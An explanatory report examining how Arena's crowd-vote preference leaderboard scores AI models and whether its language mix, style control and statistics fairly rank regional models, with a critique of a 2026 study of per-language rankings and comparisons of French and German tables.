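# Whether Western-hosted preference leaderboards fairly measure models built for other languages and values

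## How a preference leaderboard turns votes into scores

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by asking members of the public which of two answers they like better. The best known is Arena, a free website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, names that still appear in much of the literature. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as a student project and later turned it into a company, which says it raised $100 million in seed funding. Arena does not pay its voters and, according to its *FAQ*, earns its income by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

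Developers advertise their places in this ranking, and policy reports quote its scores as evidence of how far apart countries are in AI. The models come from many countries, with entries from Baidu and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Upstage in South Korea. Some are regional models, built mainly for a language other than English or a country other than the United States. Whether an American website open to anyone ranks such models fairly depends first on how it turns votes into scores.

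### From prompt to vote

A battle begins when a visitor types a prompt of their choice. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper, that they offered no preset questions because they wanted the variety of real use. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not count towards the ranking.

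The leaderboard doesn't define "better" for voters. Chiang and colleagues doubted that they could hold a large crowd to one grading rubric, so they asked voters only to compare two answers. One voter may reward a correct date, another a friendly tone, and a third an answer in Korean that does not read like a translation, but the vote doesn't record the reason. The researchers report that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters, which eases concerns about careless voting more than concerns about differences in taste.

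Users can continue a conversation after voting. Since a redesign in May 2025, the site has then drawn two new models and given both the winning answer as context. LMArena found that about 70% of votes from April to July 2025 were the first in their session, while the longest session ran to 118 votes. Counting the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model (Google's family) and raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better when the earlier answers in the conversation came from other Gemini models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a related correction from May 2026, when the company began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into battles. In those votes, Arena found a bias towards the left-hand answer and an advantage for models from the same company as the preceding answers, and it adjusted the calculation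 for both.

Arena also discards some votes. According to the changelog, a limit on very common prompts removes about 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity ("What is your name?") removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, another filter has dropped users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena says this filter targets arbitrary voting. The method in the founding paper compares a new user's votes with earlier users' votes on the same pairs of models. If the current filter works similarly, it could also drop users whose tastes are consistent but unusual.

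### From votes to scores

Arena scores models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons of any kind that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every competitor one number, its strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths. A computer finds the strengths, for all models at once, that make the recorded votes most probable. This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, whereas a model could raise a plain win percentage by meeting weak ones. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

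The strengths come out as small numbers around zero. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* gives the last step: multiply by 400 and add 1,000, so that the results fall in the range of chess ratings. LMArena calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation". On the chess scale the formula reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B) / 400))

If model A leads model B by 39 points, the formula predicts that voters will prefer A's answer about 55.6% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556. Two equal models would each get 50%. The top model led the second by 7 points on 22 November 2026, which gives a predicted share of 51%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%. Leads add up, so if A is 39 points above B and B is 39 above C, the predicted share for A against C is 61%, even if voters never compared those two.

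The gap in points between two models depends on how the leaderboard counts ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note that the founding paper's method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. So a 55.6% win rate may describe a pair in which A wins 45.6% of battles, loses 34.4% and ties the remaining 20%. Half-wins move every pair closer to an even split, which narrows the gaps between scores. In mid-November 2026, Arena had its top model at 1526 and Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, at 1281, a gap of 245 points. In a version of the table without ties, the same two models stood at 1550 and 1200, a gap of 350 points.

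### Why the scores have no zero

Adding 500 points to every score would not change the formula's predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The votes therefore cannot determine the level of the scale, and somebody has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero. In its July 2025 analysis, LMArena held mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, an old open model from Mistral, at 1114 in every calculation and placed all the others relative to it.

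The anchor changes over time. The same Mistral model scored 1197 in the mid-November 2026 table, so comparing a score from that table with one from July 2025 requires first subtracting a common reference model's score in the same table from each. The sample calculation in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code behind the leaderboard, uses no anchor and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1124, while the live table of November 2026 gave it 1445. The two scores are based on different sets of votes, but most of the gap comes from where each scale is centered.

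Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference, so a gap expressed as a percentage of a score is meaningless. This includes the "2.7%" gap between countries that has entered policy debate. A model at 1500 is 2.7% ahead of one at 1461. Subtracting 1,000 from both scores raises the lead to 8.5% (500 against 461), but the votes are the same and the predicted preference for the leader is still 55.6%.

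### Uncertainty and style

Each score has a margin of error, as in 1526±10, that gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values given the number of votes. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so quadrupling the votes halves it. In mid-November 2026 the leading model had 4,273 votes and a margin of 10 points, while an older Anthropic model with 84,375 votes had a margin of 3.

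Arena turns these margins into a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold. A model's worst place is one plus the number of models whose upper limit exceeds its own lower limit. In November, the leader's lower limit was 1516 and the next three models had upper limits of 1527, 1517 and 1513, so the leader's spread ran from first to third. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, but a ranking fitted to a subset of the votes can rest on far fewer. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) put a Baidu model first in its French ranking of December 2025, with 179 votes, a margin of error of 47 points and a rank spread from 1 to 38.

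A confidence interval reflects only the random sampling error among the people who vote. Ten million more votes from the same group would shrink the interval almost to zero, but the ranking could still be wrong for people outside it.

Style control addresses a different concern, that voters reward presentation. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation for an answer's length and its use of headers, bold text and lists. Each term measures the difference between the two answers as a share of their total, so 500 against 520 tokens (word fragments) counts as nearly equal and 20 against 40 as a large difference. The calculation estimates how much of each win is associated with these features and attributes the rest to the model's score. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini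 and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. LMArena later experimented with a version that also covers emoji and emotional tone.

Li and colleagues concede that long answers may also be better answers, in which case the correction unfairly lowers a model's score. The correction poses another problem for regional models, because a calculation over all votes estimates a single preference for length and layout and applies it to all voters. If Japanese voters liked shorter answers than American voters do, the correction would use a blend of the two preferences, weighted towards whichever group voted more.

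### What "fairly" can mean

People who call Arena unfair to a model may be making any of four complaints, and one may be justified for a given model when the others are not.

A company that builds a model for Korean speakers wants to please Korean speakers, so a ranking based on other people's votes may accurately reflect those voters' preferences but be irrelevant to the company. Arena reweights its votes so that frequently drawn pairs of models do not dominate, but this does not change the mix of voters. The relevant evidence is the language mix of the votes, in which English has the largest share, and the results of regional arenas, which collect votes from the speakers of one language or the public of one country.

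A second complaint would apply even if the voters were perfectly representative. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each language model one strength, but groups of voters may disagree. Suppose nine voters in ten prefer model A to model B by 60 to 40, and the remaining tenth, who share a language, prefer B by 80 to 20. Together they choose A 56% of the time, so the global ranking, fitted to all votes, puts A about 42 points ahead. A language ranking, fitted only to votes on the smaller group's prompts, would put B about 241 points ahead. Both rankings summarize their votes correctly, but the global one reflects the preferences of hardly anyone in the smaller group. The extent of this problem in practice can be measured by comparing the global ranking with the language rankings, and by looking at political subjects, where people might disagree most.

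A vote measures which answer a voter prefers, which may not be the accurate one. A hospital in Jakarta may care whether a model gets a dosage right, and a ministry in Warsaw may care whether it knows local law. But voters usually ask questions because they do not know the answers, so a fluent but wrong answer can win a battle. Tests with checkable answers can help with this problem, as can model judges, which are AI models that choose the better answer in place of a human voter, though their own biases must be accounted for.

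The last complaint is that models do not compete on the same terms, which would matter even if the right people voted and judged the right things. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy document, restricts the list to models that are generally available to the global public, lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, and allows the site to enter some models in battles more often than others. Arena says the reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often a model appears. That addresses the effect of uneven sampling on scores, but not what a developer learns from private testing or the exclusion of a model whose maker serves only one country. The relevant evidence is which models enter and how often they battle.

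Comparisons between countries inherit all of these problems, since they usually take the best model from each country and subtract.

When Chiang and colleagues write that, with high probability, "no model's performance is understated", they mean relative to the score that unlimited votes from the same kind of voters would produce. That meaning is too narrow for questions of fairness between languages and countries. In the wider sense used here, a leaderboard understates a model if it places the model lower than a named alternative measure would, and overstates it if it places the model higher. The alternative might be the votes of people who speak the model's main language, or a test with checkable answers. Each claim has to name its alternative, because a model can be understated against one and overstated against another. For example, its home public may like it far better than Arena's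 voters do while it gets more facts wrong than its neighbours in the ranking.

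## Who votes on Arena and in which languages

In January 2024, 77% of the conversations on Arena were in English and 5% in Chinese. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each had less than 2%, although Chiang and colleagues counted 149 languages in all. The English share has since fallen. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that slightly more than half of battles from April to July 2025 were in English and the rest were in about a hundred other languages.

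Russian accounts for part of the change. On 22 November 2026, Arena had 1,006,195 votes on Russian prompts, or 10.9% of the votes in its global ranking. That is at least five times the Russian share of early 2024. French has not grown as much. Arena had 52,096 French votes on 21 December 2025, about 1.1% of the 4.7 million votes in a copy of its main table from earlier that month. The 5% figure for Chinese is nearly three years old and, given how much the Russian share has changed, may be out of date. Researchers can now trace such changes because Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, with a date and category for each entry.

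LMArena's 2025 figure is a share of sessions, because the analysis counted only the first vote in each one. The ranking uses later votes too, so a group that casts more votes per session than others has a larger share of the votes than of the sessions. For example, if speakers of one language opened 10% of the sessions and cast three votes in each, while everyone else averaged 1.25, those speakers would cast 21% of the votes.

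The language label describes the prompt and gives little information about the person who wrote it. A programmer in Warsaw who types a question about Python in English adds to the English share. Voters are therefore probably more international than the language mix suggests, which weakens the charge that Arena simply records American taste. But the programmer's vote doesn't help a Polish model much, because the battle tests the model's English. One label can also cover very different groups of voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) sorts the votes that LMArena released from mid-2025 into 116 languages. It treats Chinese as a single language, so prompts from Taipei and Chengdu get the same label. Its list also includes Klingon and Volapük, which suggests either playful users or mistakes in language detection.

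### Where Chinese-language votes come from

Arena's published data doesn't show where its Chinese-language voters live. The main fields of the dataset that LMArena released include the conversation, the result and a session number, but not the voter's country. The company could estimate countries from IP addresses, which Chiang and colleagues used to look for anomalous voters. It is also unclear how easily people in mainland China can open Arena, since the state blocks many foreign websites.

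If people in mainland China need a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to reach Arena, then mainland voters are probably a small group with the skill and motive to get one. Most Chinese-language votes might then come from Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Chinese speakers elsewhere. Both groups could judge a model from Baidu or Alibaba quite differently from the public those companies mainly serve, and the direction is hard to guess. Readers in Taiwan may dislike mainland vocabulary, while an engineer in Shenzhen who uses a VPN to reach an American site may want local models to do well. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that Chinese researchers built for a Chinese audience.

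Free access to leading models may also help explain the growth of Russian on Arena, since it matters more in a country whose residents find it hard to pay American companies. If so, the language mix depends partly on sanctions and payment restrictions, and only loosely on how many people speak each language. This is a guess, and testing it would take data on voters' countries.

### What is known about the voters

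By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 243,000 votes, an average of 2.7 each. The average gives little information about the heaviest voters, and the released data do not identify them. A session number links the votes within one sitting, but a person who comes back the next day appears as a new user. For simplicity, Moondra and colleagues treat every vote as coming from a separate user, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

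Repeat voting also makes the margins of error too narrow if the calculation treats 200 votes cast by 15 people as 200 independent opinions. A few enthusiasts have little effect on the global ranking, which has millions of votes, but they could decide a model's place in a ranking for a small language, where it may have fewer than 200 votes.

Chiang and colleagues expected the crowd to consist mainly of hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, and warned that this could bias the results. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly complained that tests like Arena's skew towards uses that are often not "what any normal person does in your product", in remarks quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Meta's own models compete on the leaderboard, so he had an interest in criticising it, but Arena's founders had already conceded much of the point.

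The number of people who vote on Arena is less certain than some reports suggest. Asplund's investor note, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, says that 5 million people a month grade answers for free, drawn by access to unreleased models. *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Messenger Bot, attributes a similar figure to Arena itself, but as a count of users, and adds that they hold about 60 million conversations a month. The vote totals fit the second version better. The text leaderboard gained about 4.5 million votes in the 50 weeks before 22 November 2026, or roughly 390,000 a month. Even if each vote came from a different person, only about 8% of 5 million users would have voted on text in a typical month. Arena also collects votes on its image, video and coding leaderboards, and it discards some votes, but voters still look like a small minority of users. They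 probably care more about comparing models than users who just want an answer do.

### What the voters ask

LMArena's 2025 prompt figures fit this picture of a technical crowd. About 37% of prompts counted as "hard", meaning specific and demanding, and 26% involved coding. Another 21% tested whether a model follows detailed instructions, 12% asked for creative writing and 7% were about mathematics. Some prompts fall into more than one category.

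These numbers are rough, because an AI model assigns the labels. In LMArena's own test, that model identified only about 60% of the prompts that a panel of four other models had marked as hard, which suggests the share of hard prompts is too low. The coding share is probably too high. In October 2025, Arena narrowed that category after finding prompts that only looked like code.

The mix has since become more technical. Arena converts 10% of ordinary chats into battles and has counted their votes since May 2026. It says these chats skew towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following.

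Topics matter because the gap between two models can be wide on one subject and almost nothing on another. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and used a model to judge GPT-4's answers against those of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on recommending films. A crowd that mostly asked about films would have rated the two models almost equally. Similarly, a regional model that is strongest in local law, idiom or school subjects has few chances to show it when a quarter of the prompts are about code.

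The main check on the quality of the votes relied on a similar group of people. Chiang and colleagues asked experts, all graduate students at Berkeley, to re-judge 160 battles for each of two pairs of models. The experts agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

### How the language mix enters the score

A simple case with two models shows how much the mix can matter. The win rates here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a regional model wins 65% of its battles against a rival when the prompt is in its own language, and 42% when it is in any other. Its overall win rate is the average of the two, weighted by the share of votes in each group:

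overall win rate = share × 65% + (1 − share) × 42%

If the model's language supplies 5% of the votes, its overall win rate is 0.05 × 65 + 0.95 × 42 = 43.2%, which puts it about 48 points behind on the Arena scale. The table gives results for other shares, including the actual shares for French and Russian.

| Share of votes in the model's language | Overall win rate | Position against the rival |
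|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (French, December 2025) | 42.3% | 54 points behind |
| 5% (Chinese, January 2024) | 43.2% | 48 points behind |
| 10.9% (Russian, November 2026) | 44.5% | 38 points behind |
| 34.8% | 50.0% | level |
| 45% | 52.4% | 16 points ahead |

Voters' preferences and the two models are the same in every row. Each extra percentage point of votes in the model's language raises its score by about 1.6 points. The model would lead by about 108 points among speakers of that language alone and trail by 56 among everyone else. A global ranking in which the language has a 5% share of votes therefore understates the model by roughly 155 points relative to its speakers' votes, and slightly overstates it relative to everyone else's.

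The language mix affects every pair of models in the full ranking in the same way, and it also complicates comparisons over time. Suppose another invented model wins 55% of its English battles against a rival and 48% of the rest. It leads by about 24 points when English makes up 77% of the votes, and by 11 when English makes up 52%. A reader who saw the lead halve might conclude that the rival had improved, when only the language mix had changed.

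The mix of languages on Arena matters because preferences differ between languages. Moondra and colleagues find much closer agreement among votes in one language than among all votes together. If preferences were the same in every language, changing the mix would not change a model's win rate.

### Whose mix would be the right one

Arena could reweight its existing votes, as survey companies routinely do when their sample doesn't match the population. To give a group 20% of the say when it cast 5% of the votes, Arena would count each of its votes four times and each of the others 0.84 times. In the first example above, this would cut the regional model's deficit from 48 points to 24. The results would be noisier because they would depend heavily on a small number of votes, but justifying the 20% is the harder problem.

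One option is to weight each language by its number of speakers. Counting only native speakers would put Mandarin far ahead of English and give Hindi and Bengali large weights. Including people who learned a language later would bring English back to the top, but would count anyone who speaks two languages twice. Both methods would count many people who have never used a chatbot.

Weighting votes by each country's number of internet users would better reflect the people who might use a model. But China has more internet users than any other country, so a model's rank would depend heavily on mainland Chinese opinion. Arena may have few votes from there, and giving them more weight would not make them representative.

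Weighting a ranking of AI models by AI use would require data on users' languages as well as on visits to chatbot websites, because the visit figures record the home country of the website. The research organization RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* estimates that monthly visits to the major chatbot websites tripled between April 2024 and August 2025, to nearly 8.2 billion. About 93% of the August 2025 visits went to American models. These shares are unstable. A blog summary, Conversable Economist's *US China competition for AI markets* (2026), reports that Chinese sites had 2% to 3% of visits in 2024, 13% in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, and about 6% that August.

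Weighting by use is also circular. People whose language the models handle badly have less reason to use them, so their votes would count for little, and a regional model that served them well would gain almost nothing in the ranking.

Different weights can therefore produce different rankings. The regional model in the first example would beat its rival if its language had more than about 35% of the weight, and lose otherwise. The right weights depend on whom the ranking is for, so statistics cannot determine them.

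A reasonable defence of Arena is that it measures the preferences of the people who use it. They bring their own questions, and nobody has picked the weights to favour a country or a company. Any correction would give that power to whoever chose the target population. The rise of Russian shows that the mix of users can change as new groups arrive. A developer who wants to please technically minded people, about half of whom write in English, would struggle to find a better sample.

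But the defence covers only claims about those users. Fifty thousand French votes from self-selected visitors, many of them perhaps programmers, are weak evidence of what the French public prefers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's own arena for collecting prompts and votes in French.

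## How rankings change when votes are split by language

Moondra and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and MIT tried to measure how much preferences differ between languages. In May 2026 they concluded that the global ranking is "largely misleading" and that much of the apparent noise in the votes is disagreement between language groups.

The study used battles from April to July 2025, which LMArena (2025) had released as open data. Dropping the "both bad" votes left 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, on 52 models. The study fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking to all of these votes, then separate rankings for each language, each language family (such as Slavic, or Afro-Asiatic, which includes Arabic and Hausa), each of ten kinds of task, and combinations such as creative writing in German. Leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes gave 388 rankings to compare with the global one.

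The group rankings look far more decisive than the global one. This may partly reflect real differences between languages, but much of it could come from fitting rankings to very few votes.

### Votes that cancel out

Suppose two models meet in 100 battles and one of them wins 64. The loser's 36 votes offset 36 of the winner's, so 72 votes cancel out and 28 remain. Moondra and colleagues put the share of cancelled votes in the whole dataset at 72.28% in their introduction but at "nearly two-thirds" in their abstract, and they do not explain the difference. Including ties in the total does not reconcile the two figures, since that lowers the share to 59%.

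Either share would be unsurprising even if every language group had the same tastes. As the example shows, when 72% of decisive votes cancel out, the more popular model in a typical pair has won about 64% of them. Voters bring different prompts, and the weaker of two good models will answer some of them better. Moondra and colleagues also note that Arena tends to match models of similar strength, which increases the number of cancelled votes.

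They add that no model in the global top 50 has more than a 53% chance of beating another. They calculated this from the 50-point gap between first and 50th place on Arena's website in May 2026, but used the constant e (about 2.718) as the base instead of 10. With base 10, which the formula behind Arena scores uses, the chance is 57%. Their own results confirm that 10 is the right base. They report that the global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in 10.3% of votes. That requires a lead of 147 points in base 10 or 339 in base e, and their whole global ranking spans only 277.

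Two models can be statistically distinguishable even when the gap between them is small, so a small gap alone does not justify calling the top 50 "statistically indistinguishable". In June 2026, Arena scored two models from the Chinese company Moonshot at 1462 and 1417, each with a margin of error of 5 points. The first could rank anywhere from 23rd to 43rd and the second from 76th to 109th. Voters would prefer the stronger model only 56% of the time, but these ranges do not overlap.

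### Why small groups look decisive

The main evidence that voters within a language agree is the spread of a ranking, which is the top model's score minus the bottom model's. In the global ranking, the spread is 277 points, from 1144 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 867 for Mistral's Magistral. Moondra and colleagues report that grouping votes by language raises the spread by two orders of magnitude. They take a wider spread as a sign that voters in the group agree.

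But a wide spread can also come from too little data. A group of 50 votes on 52 models gives each model fewer than two battles on average. If a model has won its only battle, no score fits the data best, because raising the score always improves the fit. Its reported score then depends on where the software stops, or on any penalty for extreme scores. A spread 100 times wider than 277 points would imply that the bottom model beats the top one about once in 10^69 battles, which is more agreement than any real group of voters would show.

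The problem persists in larger groups. In a language with 1,000 votes, each of the 52 models would have about 38 battles, and its score would have a typical random error of about 56 points. If all 52 models were equally good, chance alone would produce a spread of about 250 points, nearly as wide as the actual global spread. The weighting adds more noise, because Moondra and colleagues follow Arena in giving more weight to battles between rarely matched pairs, so a pair that met once counts as much as a pair that met 100 times.

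As a control, the paper also fits rankings to random groups of votes and to groups based on the hour of the vote, and finds narrower spreads than in the language groups. This would be good evidence that language matters if each random group had as many votes as the language group it was compared with, but the paper does not describe how the groups were built. "Hourly" could mean one group for each of the 24 hours of the day, with about 4,500 votes each, or one for each hour of the 100-day period, with about 45 votes each. The task rankings, which also have narrow spreads, each rest on thousands of votes. The results are therefore consistent with language mattering, but also with only group size mattering.

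A second problem is that the researchers scored each group ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to. They found that the language rankings gave the actual winners higher probabilities than the global ranking, but fitting 52 model strengths to 50 votes can reproduce almost any result. They acknowledge in a footnote that they did not test the global ranking on unseen votes, and they report no such test for the group rankings either. A fairer comparison would set aside a fifth of the votes in each language, fit both rankings to the rest, and check which one better predicts the votes set aside.

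Among languages with at least 100 votes, Moondra and colleagues found that the global ranking fits some languages better than others, and that the number of votes hardly explains the variation. Small languages contribute almost nothing to the global ranking, so its fit to their votes is nearly a test on unseen data. This suggests that some real differences between languages exist. Their size is unclear because a share measured on 100 votes has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

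### Models that change places

The global top five were Gemini 2.5 Pro, two earlier previews of it, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. Each moved an average of 5 to 14 places from its global position across the language families. Grok 4 ranked last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family.

Movements of this size would matter to a developer, but they are smaller than the 22 to 26 places that a model from the top five would move on average if the order in each family had nothing to do with the global order. The family rankings therefore largely agree about which models are strong. Only 5 points separate third place from seventh in the global ranking, so a small random error can also move a model several places.

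Grok 4's last place is probably weak evidence of what Arabic speakers think of it. The version in the data dates from 9 July 2025, and the votes end on 25 July. Unless Arena had tested it anonymously beforehand, the data includes just over two weeks of votes on it, in a group of languages that are rare on the platform. It may have been compared with only a few other models.

Moondra and colleagues give an example of a ranking that orders models voters have hardly compared. In Italian creative writing, voters preferred an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon model. Voters never compared a model from one pair with a model from the other, but the calculation still ranked all four, with Llama first and GPT-4.1 mini last. If no chain of other opponents connects the two pairs, the votes contain no information about which pair is stronger.

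### Five rankings that fit almost every vote

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small set of rankings. They say a ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability of winning, for example 65%. An algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings chosen this way cover over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21%. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

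The 21% is low mainly because most battles are close. A 65% chance of winning requires a lead of about 108 points, the gap between first and 15th place in the global ranking. Most pairs of models are closer than that, so a good ranking should give them win probabilities near 50%.

The 96% is also less impressive than it sounds, because random rankings can match it. If five people each listed the 52 models in random order and claimed near certainty about every pair, each list would have a 50% chance of placing the winner of a given vote ahead. All five would be wrong 1 time in 32, so together they would cover 96.9% of the votes on average. Two lists would cover every vote if one was the reverse of the other. Extreme predictions raise coverage because a vote needs only one ranking to agree with it, and that ranking is picked after the vote is known.

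The five selected rankings also make odd clusters. They come from votes on Thai prompts, creativity in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and domain knowledge in Romanian. None of the five is for English, which has by far the most votes. If the algorithm were finding real groups of like-minded voters, it should find the largest one first. It seems to pick small groups instead, because their rankings make the most extreme predictions.

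The researchers build sets of language models with a similar method. For each vote, they weight all the rankings by how well they predicted it, then use them to estimate how likely each of the other models is to be at least as good as the winner. The algorithm picks DeepSeek-R1 first, although it was sixth in the global ranking. DeepSeek-R1 covers 29.5% of votes, compared with 10.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers select the rankings with a more exact method, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first and DeepSeek-R1 ninth. The estimates depend too much on the choice of method, and on the small groups behind the rankings, to show whether the global ranking considerably underrates DeepSeek-R1.

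### Arena's own language rankings

Arena publishes separate rankings for some of its larger languages, including French, German and Russian, and these are based on far more votes than most of the groups above. Arena had 51,497 French votes on 15 December 2025 and 108,776 German votes on 12 January 2026.

These totals go back to the start of the platform, so they overstate how much is known about current models. Each vote compares two models, so the French votes amount to 102,994 appearances. The ten top-ranked models in French account for only 4,995 of these, about 5%. The rest belong to lower-ranked models, many of them old.

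The French top six looks much like the global one. The top six models in Arena's global table of 5 December 2025 came from Google, xAI, Anthropic, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, in that order. The French table ten days later had the same order of companies, except that xAI was first and Google second.

Each Arena table has its own zero, so the comparison below uses score differences within each table. It shows how many points the best model from each of four companies was ahead of (+) or behind (−) Google's best-placed model. The German table is compared with Arena's global table of 16 January 2026. The shift is the difference in the language table minus the difference in the global table, with an approximate 95% margin of error that treats the scores as independent.

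| Company | Global, Dec 2025 | French, Dec 2025 | Shift | Global, Jan 2026 | German, Jan 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | −10 | +7 | +17 ± 47 | −13 | −52 | −39 ± 39 |
| Anthropic | −20 | −14 | +6 ± 55 | −20 | −38 | −18 ± 45 |
| OpenAI | −34 | −29 | +5 ± 49 | −32 | −38 | −6 ± 43 |
| Baidu | – | – | – | −31 | −63 | −32 ± 57 |

None of the seven shifts is clearly larger than its margin of error. The global ranking may overstate xAI relative to German-language votes, but that shift exactly equals its margin of error. If there were no real differences, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one result this extreme among seven comparisons. The global ranking is therefore consistent with the French and German votes for the leading American companies, although differences of 40 points in either direction could go undetected.

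Baidu's case is even less certain. Its best model was eighth in the global table and 12th in the German one, but these may be different models. The German table is dated 12 January 2026 and the global one 16 January, and Arena added Baidu's ernie-5.0-0110 between them, on 14 January. A company's best-placed model can also change from table to table by chance. Random errors are large in a language ranking, so a company that enters many models is more likely to have one ranked too high.

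Mistral is a French company, so its French ranking is a more direct test of whether a model does better with speakers of the language it was partly built for. The table below compares Mistral with four Chinese companies in the French and German rankings. It gives the rank of each company's best model, the range of ranks that model could plausibly hold, and its distance from Google's best model.

| Company | French, 15 December 2025 | German, 12 January 2026 |
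|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 10th (1–50), 42 behind | 14th (2–46), 66 behind |
| Z.ai | 18th (1–65), 51 behind | 28th (4–71), 90 behind |
| DeepSeek | 20th (1–75), 57 behind | 23rd (2–74), 79 behind |
| Moonshot | 23rd (2–75), 61 behind | 30th (3–81), 95 behind |
| Mistral | 27th (3–74), 65 behind | 36th (4–90), 102 behind |

Compared with its Chinese rivals, Mistral gained little or nothing from French prompts. It was 37 points closer to Google's best model in French than in German, but the four Chinese companies were also 22 to 39 points closer in French, and none of them has any obvious connection to France. A more likely explanation than a home advantage is that Google's model did unusually well in German, through skill or luck.

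Style control, a correction for length and formatting, made a much bigger difference to Mistral's place. Mistral's best model is 27th in the French ranking of 15 December, which includes the correction, and fifth in a French ranking without it, which Arena dated 21 December. This is almost certainly the same model, since it had 701 votes in the first table and 732 in the second. The two tables share about 99% of their votes, so random error cannot explain the jump. Without the correction, the gap between Mistral's best model and Google's narrowed from 65 points to 23, Z.ai's best model rose from 18th to fourth, and the best-placed xAI model fell from first to sixth.

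French voters liked Mistral's answers nearly as much as Google's, but the correction attributes about 40 points of Mistral's score to presentation. The default French ranking understates Mistral if the length and layout of its answers are part of what French users want. The correction may well affect Mistral similarly in other languages, so this result is not evidence of a distinctly French preference.

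French and German are also relatively easy cases, since both are European languages with a lot of written text online and the big American companies have good reason to support them well. The global ranking would be more likely to understate a Korean model on Korean prompts, or a Chinese model on Chinese ones. Zheng and colleagues, whose platform serves a Chinese audience, report trends that differ from Arena's. Within Arena, Russian offers the best chance of a precise answer because it has about a tenth of all votes. A model with 20,000 votes worldwide would have a margin of error of about 15 points in the Russian ranking, roughly half the margin of the leading models in French or German.

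### How few votes can change a ranking

If a model wins about half of its battles, changing one loss to a win raises its score by about 695 points divided by its number of votes. That is about 0.07 points with 10,000 votes and 3.5 points with 200.

A Baidu model was first in the French ranking of 21 December 2025 with 179 votes, one point ahead of a Google model. If one voter who chose the Baidu model's answer had chosen its opponent's, its score would have fallen by about 4 points and the Google model would have led. Nine such changes would have lowered its score by about 35 points and put it around tenth. In the global ranking of January 2026, where Baidu's best model had 4,829 votes, nine such changes would have moved that model's score by about one point.

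Even large rankings can be fragile if the leaders are close. According to Moondra and colleagues, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing fewer than 5% of the votes can change the order. The paper looks for the worst case, in which the votes removed are those that would change the ranking most. Losing the same number of votes at random would usually have much less effect. The worst case still matters because someone trying to manipulate the ranking could aim for it, and would need far fewer votes in a small language than in the global ranking.

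Arena's own adjustments can have the same effect. In January 2026 it began applying its vote filters more consistently. It reported minimal changes to the rankings overall, but warned that scores might fluctuate more for models and leaderboards with fewer votes. When Arena introduced its current weighting of pairs in July 2025, it noted that the change widened the margins of error and created more ties, especially where there were few votes per model.

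Telling two models apart takes far more votes when their scores are close. Each model needs about 610 votes if the gap is 39 points, the size of the gap behind the "2.7%" figure in policy debate, and about 9,300 if it is 10 points. In January 2026, Google's leading model had about 27,800 votes worldwide, including 500 German votes. If that share held, it would need roughly half a million votes worldwide before the German ranking could reliably separate it from a rival 10 points behind.

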